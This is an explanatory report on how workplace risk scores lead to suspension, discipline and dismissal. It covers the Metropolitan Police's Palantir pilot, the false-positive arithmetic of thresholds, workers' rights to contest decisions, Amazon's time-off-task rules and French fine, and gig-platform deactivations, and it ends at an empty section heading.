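# Automated suspension, discipline and dismissal by workplace risk scores, and the problem of retaliation

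## How does a risk score lead to a suspension or dismissal?

A workplace risk score is a number or level that estimates, from data about a worker, how likely they are to break a rule, underperform or cause harm. Warehouse operators score the pace of work. Gig platforms, which match workers to short paid jobs through an app, score the likelihood of fraud. Some large employers use insider-risk software, which profiles employees' activity to find those who may leak data, steal or commit sabotage. These are all examples of algorithmic management, in which software takes over managers' tasks of assigning work and monitoring, evaluating or disciplining workers.

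A risk score affects a worker only when a person or program acts on it. An automated employment action is a restriction, suspension, warning or dismissal that software either carries out or proposes, with the proposal taking effect unless someone intervenes. These actions sometimes affect false positives, workers the score flagged who did not do what the employer built it to detect.

Risk scores can also lead employers to punish workers for conduct that the law protects. Protected activity is conduct the law forbids employers to punish, such as organising, striking or reporting wrongdoing, and retaliation is adverse treatment of a worker because of it. Under the International Labour Organisation's *Termination of Employment Convention* (1982), a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, union membership, acting as a workers' representative and filing a complaint against an employer are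 not valid reasons for dismissal. But an employee who copies files to document a safety violation may leave much the same traces in the data used for scoring as one who copies files to sell them.

### From data to action

In 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, described a pilot it had run with the American data analytics company Palantir, using such software on its own workforce. The steps it described are the ones most scoring systems follow: data leads to a flag, then an action, then some form of review.

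The data came from records that the force already held in separate systems. Human Resources Director's *Police AI sweep catches hundreds of fraudulent employees* lists sickness logs, overtime claims, expense filings, building access data and public complaints. Except perhaps for the complaints, these records don't directly document misconduct. A spokesperson said in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* that the force used them because there was evidence of a correlation between heavy sickness, absence or overtime and failings in standards, culture and behaviour. Predictive scores generally rely on such correlations, which also cause many of their errors. For example, an officer with a chronic illness has a poor attendance record for reasons unrelated to integrity.

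Software then turns the data into an estimate. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe this step formally using loans and exam cheating as examples, and their account applies to work with little change. The decision maker wants to know *y*, which equals 1 if the person did the thing in question and 0 if not. It cannot observe *y*, but it has features, *x*, such as absences or login times. A model trained on past cases estimates *p(x)*, the probability that *y* is 1 for someone with those features. Cruder systems add up points or apply a fixed rule instead. The Metropolitan Police's announcement described "potential warning signs", including persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated system misuse, but disclosed no numeric score. It gave the example of an officer who rarely attends the workplace and has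 also declared a second job.

The system then compares *p(x)* with a threshold, τ, and flags the person only if *p(x)* is greater. The data don't determine what τ should be. Lowering it catches more guilty people but also leads to more false accusations, so whoever sets it decides how many of those are acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat setting the threshold as an ethical decision. The London force has a written attendance policy of 80 to 100% for operational officers, and it was assessing 42 senior leaders for "serious non-compliance" with its hybrid working rules. It did not say how far below the policy an officer's attendance had to fall for the breach to count as serious.

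Within about a week, police had arrested two officers, and the force had suspended two more and served them with notices of investigation for gross misconduct. The force was also assessing 98 officers for misconduct or gross misconduct over abuse of the shift-rostering system, and had sent prevention notices to around 500 others. It sent another 30 prevention notices to officers it suspected of being undeclared Freemasons, though it described this suspicion as uncorroborated. In at least those 30 cases, the employer took a formal step before confirming its suspicion.

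Professional-standards staff assess what the software flags, and serious cases go to a hearing. The head of the force's volunteer branch went through each of these steps. According to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*, investigators used device monitoring and Palantir's Foundry system to establish that he had copied intimate images of a woman with his work phone, and the force dismissed him after an accelerated misconduct hearing. By the time of the hearing, the case concerned a specific act on a specific device, which a panel can examine and an accused person can dispute. A correlation between overtime and poor standards would not have given the panel a specific act to examine. The force's use of the software remains contested. Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, blocked an earlier Palantir deal, and by December 2026 the company was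 back for a pilot (Jaffer, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*, 2026).

Employers outside policing can take much the same actions. They can restrict a worker's access to a system, a building or a class of jobs while the person keeps working, and they can undo this within minutes. Suspension removes the person from work for a time. An employee may stay on full pay, but a courier or driver loses all income from the platform at once. A formal warning may have no effect at the time, but it often counts towards a later dismissal, so an unfounded warning can harm the worker months afterwards, when the records that would refute it are harder to find. Dismissal ends the job. Platforms use the term "deactivation" for both temporary suspension and permanent closure of a worker's account, so a worker who has just received a deactivation message may not know whether they have lost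 access to paid work for two days or for good.

### How much the software does alone

Systems that use the same data and the same threshold can differ in how much they leave people to decide. In the least automated arrangement, a manager sees the score, reviews the case and decides what to do. The Metropolitan Police describes its pilot this way, saying that automation supports professional judgement without replacing it. In a more automated arrangement, the system proposes an action that takes effect unless somebody overrides it. For example, the software might draft a warning that goes out on Friday unless a supervisor cancels it. In the most automated arrangement, the system locks the account as soon as the score crosses the threshold, and any human review comes afterwards.

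For the worker, the important distinction is whether a score only informs a manager or also proposes a penalty. If a busy or indifferent manager does nothing, a worker whose score only informs stays in place, while one whose proposed penalty stands by default is warned or dismissed. Some products combine several arrangements. Microsoft's insider-risk software, for example, sorts employees into risk levels, and an employer can attach automatic restrictions to those levels.

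EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found that most current applications of algorithmic management assist or augment managers rather than fully automating decisions. That probably describes how firms set the tools up, but how managers use them day to day is harder to establish and can be disputed even in court.

A case against Meta shows why. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that 26 employees sued in July 2026 after the company announced roughly 8,000 job cuts. They allege that internal AI-assisted systems scored and ranked staff, partly from keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity and messages, and that their scores fell while they were on protected medical, parental or disability leave because nobody had paused the systems. Meta responded in a sworn declaration that business leaders, not AI, made every selection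 on documented criteria. The judge refused to halt the dismissals but found "serious questions going to the merits". The two sides' declarations conflicted sharply, and no evidence had yet been disclosed to test Meta's account.

Both accounts could be partly true. Meta's criteria included past performance ratings, and the complaint names AI-assisted performance review tools among the systems at issue. A manager who picks from a list of ratings has made a human decision, but software may have shaped the ratings.

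A decision labelled "human" may therefore have had no meaningful human review. Such review requires a person with the information, competence and authority to change the outcome. A supervisor who approves 200 proposals in an afternoon without opening the files does not provide it. Whether the law treats such a decision as solely automated is a separate question under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

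It also matters at what stage people make the judgement. Under British police vetting rules of 2025, which are separate from the Palantir pilot, dismissal is automatic once an officer's vetting clearance is withdrawn or lapses. People still judge these cases, but at the vetting stage, so an officer who waits until dismissal to object is too late. Similarly, if a worker's score affects a rating that is later used to draw up a redundancy list, it is too late to object once the list is drawn up.

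### What a worker needs in order to contest a decision

Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn of a decision, see its grounds, challenge it and have it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish it from what computer scientists call recourse, which treats the decision as correct and shows the person how to get a better one next time, such as by paying off a debt before applying for another loan. Contesting a decision starts from the possibility that it was wrong. Recourse may help a worker with a low productivity score, who can try to speed up. It doesn't help a driver whom the platform has wrongly flagged for fraud, because the driver has no fraudulent behaviour to change.

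A worker first needs notice. In administrative law, which governs decisions by public authorities, notice of a decision comes with information about how to start a review, and *Designing for Contestation* (2021) proposes applying lessons of this kind to algorithmic systems. The London police pilot fell short earlier in the process, because the force did not tell its 46,000 officers and staff that it was cross-referencing their records, according to Human Resources Director. *Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) examined the force's own data protection assessment and identified gaps in transparency and staff consultation.

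A courier who receives a notice without reasons, such as "Your account shows unusual activity", does not know whether to produce a receipt, a location trace or a medical certificate. Software can generate explanations, but these also have limits. A common type describes what would have changed the result, for example that two fewer absences would have kept the score below the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind can at best show that the model errs somewhere near the person's data, which is weak ground for overturning the decision in question. Learning the threshold also does not give the courier proof that they acted honestly.

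To contest a decision, a worker needs access to the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. The first is incorrect data, such as a warehouse log that records a broken scanner as idle time. The second is overruling evidence that the system did not take into account, such as a customer's signature for a parcel that the platform had treated as stolen. The third is what they call predictive multiplicity, where several models are equally well supported by the data but produce conflicting results for the same person, so the decision depends on an arbitrary choice among models. Workers can sometimes find the first two themselves if they can see the file. Only someone with access to the training data can show the third, which in practice means the employer or its software vendor.

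There must also be a reviewer who can reverse the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions to a discussion paper on AI, found that most respondents wanted the same processes for algorithmic decisions as for human ones, with an emphasis on human review. The 1982 convention entitles a dismissed worker to appeal to an impartial body, such as a court or labour tribunal, without having to bear the burden of proof alone. That body must have the power to examine the employer's reasons. A platform's own support desk would not meet this standard.

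*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that human involvement can also make a decision harder to contest. When a manager has the final say and treats the software's output as a recommendation, the worker must find out how the model arrived at it and how the manager used it. Managers seldom write down how they used a recommendation.

Finally, a worker who wins a challenge must get a remedy. The convention provides for reinstatement or, where that is not practicable, adequate compensation. For a worker suspended by software, the obvious remedy is payment of lost earnings. The underlying record also needs correcting, because a system that keeps the wrong data will probably flag the same person again.

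Under Article 7 of the International Labour Organisation convention, an employer must give workers a chance to defend themselves before dismissing them for conduct or performance, unless it cannot reasonably be expected to do so. An employer that lets software dismiss workers and hears them only afterwards reverses this order. But the article does not cover suspension, and the convention applies only to employed persons, so it excludes the many gig workers who are legally self-employed.

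A newer treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193 of June 2026, addresses part of that gap. It covers platform workers whatever their employment status. Its main protection against automated decisions, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* summarises it, is that workers can request a written explanation of significant adverse outcomes, and a review with appropriate human involvement for suspension, deactivation or termination. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, notes that the treaty binds only countries that have ratified it.

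### How common the tools are

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) has the best cross-country figures. It was written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. For each of these three types, the OECD gives the share of managers whose firms had adopted at least one tool.

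| | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate | Any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Four European countries (average) | 69% | 67% | 35% | 79% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% | 40% |

Monitoring is routine in the United States and the larger European economies, but tools for sanctioning poor performance are much rarer. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported having such a tool, while 23% reported having one to reward good performance. Sanctioning tools were less common than reward tools in every country.

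The kind of monitoring also differs. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, puts the share of firms that monitor workers' conversations and communications at 55% in the United States, 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. The gap matters for retaliation because organising and complaints tend to show up in messages.

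The survey counts software that only collects data about workers as algorithmic management, and many of the tools involve no AI. A manager who reports a sanctioning tool may mean a dashboard that lists slow workers or a program that issues warnings, so the 14% does not show how many firms let software discipline people on its own. The figure also covers only performance. The survey's 15 uses do not include fraud scores or insider-risk software, so a firm could lock people out every day because of a fraud score and still answer no to the question about sanctions.

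Workers report less surveillance overall than the European managers' answers might suggest, but more monitoring of communications. In an EU survey described in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 12% of workers said that their employer monitors their calls or emails, twice the share of European firms in the managers' survey. The two surveys cover different countries, one counts workers while the other counts firms, and some workers may suspect monitoring that does not take place. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a more recent EU poll, from October 2026, of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms, which found 42% using AI or algorithmic management and 36% naming performance monitoring among their current uses.

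In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who work with these tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, which was the most frequent complaint. 27% said they could not easily follow the software's logic, which would make it hard for them to give a worker reasons for a decision.

### Why most flagged workers may be innocent

How often a flag is right depends on the quality of the score and also on how rare the misconduct is. An example with invented numbers makes the second point clear. A company has 50,000 workers, of whom 50 are stealing from it. Its score flags 40 of the 50 thieves, and it wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That sounds like an excellent tool. But 1% of the 49,950 honest workers is about 500 people, so the share of flagged workers who are guilty is

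40 / (40 + 500) ≈ 7%.

The company can raise the threshold. Suppose the score then wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest workers and catches 25 thieves.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty workers flagged | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Innocent workers flagged | about 500 | about 50 |
| Share of flagged workers who are guilty | about 7% | about 33% |
| Guilty workers missed | 10 | 25 |

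Two out of three accusations are still false, and the score misses half the thieves. No threshold removes the problem as long as honest workers outnumber thieves by a thousand to one. Running the score repeatedly makes the problem worse. If the looser version ran every week and its mistakes fell at random, about 41% of honest workers would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. Real mistakes instead tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with unusual hours or long absences, which spares most of the workforce but is very hard on the rest.

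Real scores may do worse than this invented one. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) found that police misconduct is "partially predictable" from officers' records. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) reported that the 2% of Chicago officers with the highest predicted risk were six times more likely than the average officer to engage in serious misconduct. If that means six times the average rate, the top 2% account for about 12% of the officers who go on to serious misconduct, and the other 88% are not flagged. In the invented company, a score that strong would flag 1,000 workers, six of them thieves. The comparison is rough, because the ratio a score can achieve depends on how common the misconduct is. The Crime Lab called the level of predictability "far from perfect" and proposed using the score to direct supervisors' time, training and mental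 health services, where a mistaken flag does the officer little harm.

The arithmetic can also help judge when an employer could justify suspending a worker before anyone has reviewed the case. Let *p* be the share of flagged workers who are guilty, *H* the harm that suspending a guilty worker prevents during the time a review would take, and *C* the harm that suspension does to an innocent worker. Suspending first does more good than harm only if *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*. For that to be true, *H* must be more than 12.5 times *C* at the looser threshold and more than twice *C* at the stricter one.

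A brief block on bulk downloads may well pass that test even when 93% of the flagged people are innocent, because *C* is close to zero and a leak cannot be undone. An unpaid suspension of several weeks will rarely pass it for a suspected theft of ordinary size. The employer bears most of *H* and the worker most of *C*, so an employer that considers only its own losses will act early too often.

The same numbers can be used to check the reviewers. With the looser threshold, reviewers receive about 540 files, of which at most 40 concern a guilty worker. If they uphold half of the flags, they wrongly uphold at least 230.

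## What does the evidence from warehouses show?

Most of the detailed evidence on warehouse discipline concerns Amazon, largely because workers' complaints led the company to give internal records to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise. The records come from a few sites, mostly between 2017 and 2020. They cannot show how other warehouse operators discipline people, but they let a reader trace a penalty from the first scan to the dismissal letter.

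### From a scanner to a written warning

Amazon's warehouse workers scan items as they store, pick or pack them, and each scan leaves a timed record. Software uses these records to calculate two main measures. The rate is the number of items a worker handles per hour, and "time off task" is the time during which the scanner records no work. Both are simple measures that managers compare with a fixed threshold, so they belong with the cruder scoring systems described above. A worker may not be idle when the scanner is inactive.

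The rate leaves little room for variation. In October 2017 Amazon warned a New Jersey worker that he could be dismissed because his rate had dipped to 164 items an hour, against a target of about 175, according to personnel files described in Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022). He had beaten the target for weeks before that. Amazon also disciplined workers for errors, and avoiding errors could mean working more slowly. Gerald Bryson, who counted stock at the company's Staten Island warehouse, slowed down after a written warning about miscounts. His managers then faulted him for counting 295 items an hour when they expected 478.

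Amazon says its targets are fair because they reflect what most of a site's team is achieving in a given week. This keeps a target within most people's reach, but the target can also rise as the team speeds up. If a site set its target at the pace that 95% of workers reach, 5% would miss it every week, however fast everyone worked.

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) is a copy of the rules on time off task that managers at Staten Island were using in 2019. The software adds up every gap of at least five minutes in a worker's tracked activity. Each shift, every manager looks up the "top offender", the worker with the most time off task, and asks that person to account for the gaps. The manager subtracts time lost to "true barriers", such as a fault in the tracking. The penalty depends on the remaining minutes and the worker's record over the previous 12 months.

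| Time off task in one day, after deductions | No earlier warning | First written warning on record | Final written warning on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 2 hours or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker could therefore lose their job over three half-hours in a year, which is less than 0.1% of a full-time working year of about 2,000 hours.

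A sample case in Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers* (2022) shows that a worker's answers in the interview can decide whether they receive a warning. The software listed five gaps in one worker's shift in March 2019. Amazon excused a visit to the toilet and an equipment fault, but not the 15 minutes spent going to the wrong floor, the 10 minutes talking to a colleague or the 11 minutes that the worker could not remember. Those three gaps come to 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. If the worker had remembered a good reason for the 11 minutes, the total would have been 25 and no warning would have followed.

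In a more serious case from the same year, the software recorded 3 hours and 57 minutes off task in a single day. The worker could justify 1 hour and 12 minutes of it, and Amazon dismissed them for the remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes. To keep the job, the worker would have had to explain another 46 minutes.

In these cases, the burden of proof falls on the worker, because a scanner gap counts against them until they give a reason that the manager accepts. Some workers told Vice that they could not see how much time off task they had accumulated, which would make it hard to note reasons during the shift. They also said they skipped water and toilet breaks because they feared being disciplined. Amazon said in 2024 that employees in its fulfilment network can see their own performance at any time.

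### The Baltimore documents

The best-known evidence that software dismisses warehouse workers is a September 2018 letter, which Lecher (2019) made public in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. A lawyer for Amazon wrote it to the labour board in response to a dismissed worker's complaint. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency, roughly 10% of the workforce there. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the letter said the system generated warnings and terminations over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors".

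Amazon disowned that description as soon as it became public, saying that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees and that managers can intervene. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company attributed the statements to an error by its outside lawyer and was trying to correct the record with the labour board. According to the letter, managers could stop a warning if a worker's explanation satisfied them, but after several warnings the system ended the worker's employment.

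The number of dismissals is better supported than the account of how they happened. Amazon confirmed to Business Insider that it had dismissed hundreds of people at the site for productivity reasons, and said its dismissal rate had since fallen. Amazon's lawyer described the mechanism in a signed statement to a federal agency, but Amazon later retracted that description. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a warning that goes out unless a manager stops it is an automated employment action in the sense used here, even if managers stop many of them.

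Amazon later said that fewer than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or missed rates. That cannot have been true of Baltimore a year or two earlier. For 300 dismissals to be less than 1% of the total, more than 30,000 people would have had to leave a site that employed around 3,000. Either Baltimore was very different from the rest of the company, or Amazon had greatly changed its practice by 2019, or it had changed how it recorded the reasons for terminations.

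In June 2021 Amazon said it would average time off task over a longer period before approaching a worker, though it did not say how long. It also told Reuters that the older write-ups did not reflect its current policies and that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers they should have coached. Critics still describe the system as automatic. Gagandeep Kaur, an organiser at a Canadian warehouse workers' centre, refers to an "auto termination process" in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*.

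### How often Amazon disciplined people

Dismissals are a small part of the discipline at these sites. In Bryson's case, which concerned his dismissal after a safety protest, Amazon reported how many "disciplines" it had issued at three warehouses in the year to April 2020. The term covers warnings, suspensions and dismissals for any reason.

| Warehouse | Disciplines in a year | Approximate workforce | Disciplines per 100 workers |
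|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | more than 15,000 | 4,200 | about 360 |
| Staten Island, New York | more than 13,000 | 5,300 | about 245 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | more than 5,000 | 4,800 | about 105 |

The last column overstates what an average worker experienced. More people work at a warehouse over a year than are counted in its headcount, so the disciplinary actions were spread across more workers. Two of the headcounts also date from December 2020. Only some of the disciplinary actions were for productivity. Amazon said that most of its critical feedback concerns attendance, although Reuters could not verify this without the full records.

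Robbinsville issued more than three times as many disciplines per worker as North Haven. Differences in the kind of work may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that local managers had a good deal of influence over how often a recorded lapse led to a penalty.

Vice also obtained a list of 18 people whom Amazon dismissed at Staten Island between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for more than two hours off task in one day. At the site's average pace, managers would have issued about 2,000 disciplinary actions in those eight weeks, so these dismissals made up around 1% of the total. Most workers disciplined under the system would have received a warning. One New Jersey worker who was off task for six minutes received a reprimand during the same shift, at 2:57 a.m.

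### The French fine

In France the dispute was about whether Amazon could lawfully collect such detailed data at all. The country's data protection regulator fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's large French warehouses, €32 million on 27 December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator's own account, lists three indicators that it held unlawful under the GDPR:

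- The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" recorded any scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise tracking to run its warehouses, but objected that these three indicators were too intrusive. The fast-scan alert monitored storage work to the nearest second and could record an error against a worker for being quick. The two measures of inactivity could mean that workers had to justify every pause. The regulator thought Amazon already had enough other indicators to maintain quality and safety. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* puts the number of quality indicators at 43. The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data on every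 worker for 31 days, when it considered weekly totals enough to plan shifts, assess staff and identify training needs.

Amazon replied that it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control each worker's movements. But it said it would switch off the alert for fast scanning and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported. It also appealed.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful. It held that they went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions. However, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the Conseil d'État agreed with the regulator that keeping the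 indicators for 31 days without distinguishing between purposes breached the GDPR's rule that organisations hold no more personal data than they need. It cut the fine to €15 million.

The judges read the indicators more narrowly than the regulator had. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that they thought the fast-scan alert served to catch misplaced stock and did not affect how quickly people had to work. They noted that idle time registered only after ten consecutive minutes, and said the latency indicator covered only the moments before and after scheduled breaks. That is much less intrusive than recording every pause of a minute.

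After the ruling, a French warehouse can measure inactivity much as the Staten Island warehouse did, but it must justify how long it keeps the results. Shorter storage limits the case an employer can build against a worker, but it can also remove evidence the worker needs. If a warning counts for 12 months and the employer deletes the underlying scans after a few weeks, a worker who faces dismissal in month 11 can no longer show that the first warning was based on data from a faulty scanner.

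### Speed, discipline and injuries

Discipline for slowness can harm workers who never receive a warning, if it leads them to work at a pace that injures them. This is the central charge in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff concluded that Amazon imposes speed requirements despite its public denials. Besides the hourly rate and time off task, they describe a limit on how long a worker may take over each task. They also found that Amazon disciplines people for moving too slowly.

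The staff's evidence came mostly from workers. Nearly 500 people sent in accounts, and the staff conducted 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. Amazon produced 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. People with a grievance are more likely to send in an account, so the accounts can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Amazon made a similar point when it compared the number of interviews with its US workforce of more than 800,000.

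The staff took the injury figures from data that Amazon reports publicly, so the figures do not depend on these volunteers. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average. In each of the previous seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in the rest of the industry. The second gap is wider, presumably because the warehousing average includes Amazon's own warehouses, and Amazon is large enough to raise it.

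In its rebuttal, Amazon argued that its sites, which average 1,400 employees in this comparison, should be compared with employers that have more than 1,000 staff. It also pointed out that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries became faster. If speed caused injuries, it said, the rate should have risen. But by its own account, Amazon sped up delivery by moving stock closer to customers, and it redesigned workstations over the same period. Those changes could have reduced injuries even if pressure on individual workers was still causing some.

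An internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, provides more direct evidence. During the pandemic, the company temporarily gave workers more time off and paused discipline for those who missed speed requirements. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the study linked both policies to lower injury risk and recommended making them permanent. Company leaders refused, saying this might "negatively impact" productivity.

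The study is suggestive, but the pandemic also changed much else in the warehouses. According to an article archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of automated systems, Amazon did not announce the pause clearly at Staten Island, so some people still feared for their jobs if they slowed down. If that fear was widespread, the study would have underestimated the effect of removing the threat.

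Amazon says that its own economists found the study flawed and that the company never used it. It also relies on a Washington State case in which a judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling weakens the claim that Amazon's pace is unlawful, but it does not explain why the company's warehouses record more injuries than others.

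### Warehouse quota laws

California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, was the first of several US state laws on warehouse quotas. It requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them, including the penalty for missing it. Employers may not punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, or one that leaves no time for meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. A worker who believes that a quota has prevented any of these can ask for the last 90 days of their own work speed data.

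The law defines a quota as a required speed or quantity of work within a set time, which workers can be penalized for missing. An hourly rate fits this definition. Time off task fits less well, because it limits inactivity without requiring any particular output. Even the rate has been disputed. In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of about $5.9 million against Amazon for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and said that it has no fixed quotas, since it evaluates workers against their colleagues. But a target that moves with the team's performance is harder for a worker to plan for than a fixed one, which makes written notice more useful.

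A federal bill would have extended these rules nationwide. Senator Edward J. Markey (2024) and three colleagues introduced the Warehouse Worker Protection Act in May 2024, and a bipartisan version followed in September. The bill would have banned dangerous speed quotas and required companies to disclose the quotas they apply.

This kind of disclosure only partly helps workers contest a decision. With the written standard and 90 days of data, a worker can check whether the employer applied its own rule correctly. But the data will not show why a scanner was inactive, which was the point in dispute in both Staten Island cases.

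### Who decides, and what the records leave out

Formally, people decided the Staten Island cases. A manager had to interview the worker, and human resources had to approve any penalty before the manager delivered it. If the case could end in a final warning or dismissal, the interview took place in an office with someone from human resources, and the worker wrote a statement. Amazon sometimes checked workers' explanations against video, which in one case disproved what a worker had said.

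Managers had less freedom than the list of steps suggests. The software selected the workers they interviewed, and the table of minutes set the penalty. The manager decided only which gaps to excuse, normally by the end of the worker's next shift. At a site that issued about 36 disciplines a day, managers can't have spent long on most cases. Still, that decision could reduce a dismissal to a final warning, and it let managers treat two workers with the same scanner record differently.

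Some workers could also appeal, either to a panel made up mostly of fellow hourly workers or to the head of the site. Amazon did not allow appeals from agency staff or anyone with fewer than 90 days of continuous employment. A panel of colleagues may know better than human resources how often scanners fail or supervisors send people to the wrong floor.

The published records do not show how often these safeguards worked. They do not give the share of interviews in which a manager's deductions brought a worker below 30 minutes, the share of appeals that succeeded, or the number of workers who exceeded 30 minutes but were passed over because a colleague on the same shift had more. Without the first two figures, nobody can estimate the rate of false positives, and even an estimate based on them would miss workers who had a good reason but could not remember it.

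Some evidence of error comes from a related system, Amazon's leave software. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, carried an account of how the software jammed during the pandemic and sent out a "blizzard" of job-abandonment notices. The account also describes inadvertent firings. Those mistakes came from leave records, not scanners, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of time-off-task measurements.

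Amazon probably holds many of the missing records, because its guidelines told human resources staff to keep the interview record and supporting documents for appeals. In Bryson's case, the labour board demanded the thousands of disciplinary notices behind the yearly totals, but Amazon told the judge that producing them would be "unduly burdensome". It instead handed over scores of personnel files, with just over 600 notices from 2015 to 2021. Reuters could not establish whether they were representative.

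## What does the evidence from gig platforms show?

Gig platforms often close a worker's account before hearing from the worker, whereas a manager at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse had to interview workers before penalising them. European data protection regulators provide the most detailed evidence of how this happens because they can inspect a company's databases, but their evidence covers only a few companies. Evidence on US platforms comes mostly from the platforms' published policies and interviews with workers.

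### What triggers a deactivation

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) analyses the deactivation policies of six ride, shopping and delivery platforms in the United States: Uber, Lyft, Shipt, Instacart, DoorDash and Amazon Flex. The grounds for deactivation range from theft and violence to late deliveries, frequent cancellations and low customer ratings. The table also draws on what regulators found at Uber in Europe and at Foodinho, the Italian company that runs Glovo's deliveries. Some of the innocent causes in the last column come from workers' accounts, and others are only plausible.

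| Trigger | What the platform records | How an honest worker could set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud signal | A detour, an uncompleted trip, shifts booked at inhuman speed | A closed road, a passenger who never appears |
| Customer rating | An average of recent scores | A shop that has run out of what the customer ordered |
| Cancellation or lateness | Missed shifts, late or failed deliveries | A warehouse that hands over parcels late |
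| Failed face check | A selfie that does not match the photo on file | Poor light, an app that crashes |
| Customer complaint | A report that an order never arrived | A thief who takes the parcel from the doorstep |

Some fraud signals are much more reliable than others. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection regulator, describes rules at Foodinho that leave little room for error. One flagged riders who had booked two or more shifts on different days in under a second, which suggests a bot. Another flagged two accounts in the same person's name working in different places at the same time, which means somebody else was using one of them.

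Uber's rules involved more guesswork. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended some European drivers when its systems concluded that they had driven a longer route than necessary to raise the fare, or had accepted a trip they never meant to finish. Software can record a route or a cancellation, but it has to infer the driver's intention. A driver who accepts a trip, notices that the pickup is too far away and cancels may leave much the same record as one who never intended to complete it.

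A complaint can also be false or mistaken. The Texan delivery company Favor deactivated one courier in 2020 for allegedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data showing that she had completed it. Favor reinstated her a week later, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

The evidence that Amazon Flex dismisses people automatically is weaker. Flex pays self-employed drivers to deliver parcels in their own cars, and rates each driver's standing as "Fantastic", "Great", "Fair" or "At-Risk". Drivers with the lowest standing risk deactivation. A driver in Houston told Human Rights Watch that his warehouse was running an hour late and that he stayed beyond his shift to finish the route. He could not reach one address, and Amazon lowered his standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk". He emailed an explanation, without success.

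His case shows how a warehouse's delay can lower a driver's score, but he had not lost his account. Amazon told Human Rights Watch in May 2025 that it does not terminate Flex drivers using automated technology and that "there is always a human involved". It did not explain what that person checks, or how often they reject a proposed termination.

### How a temporary block becomes permanent

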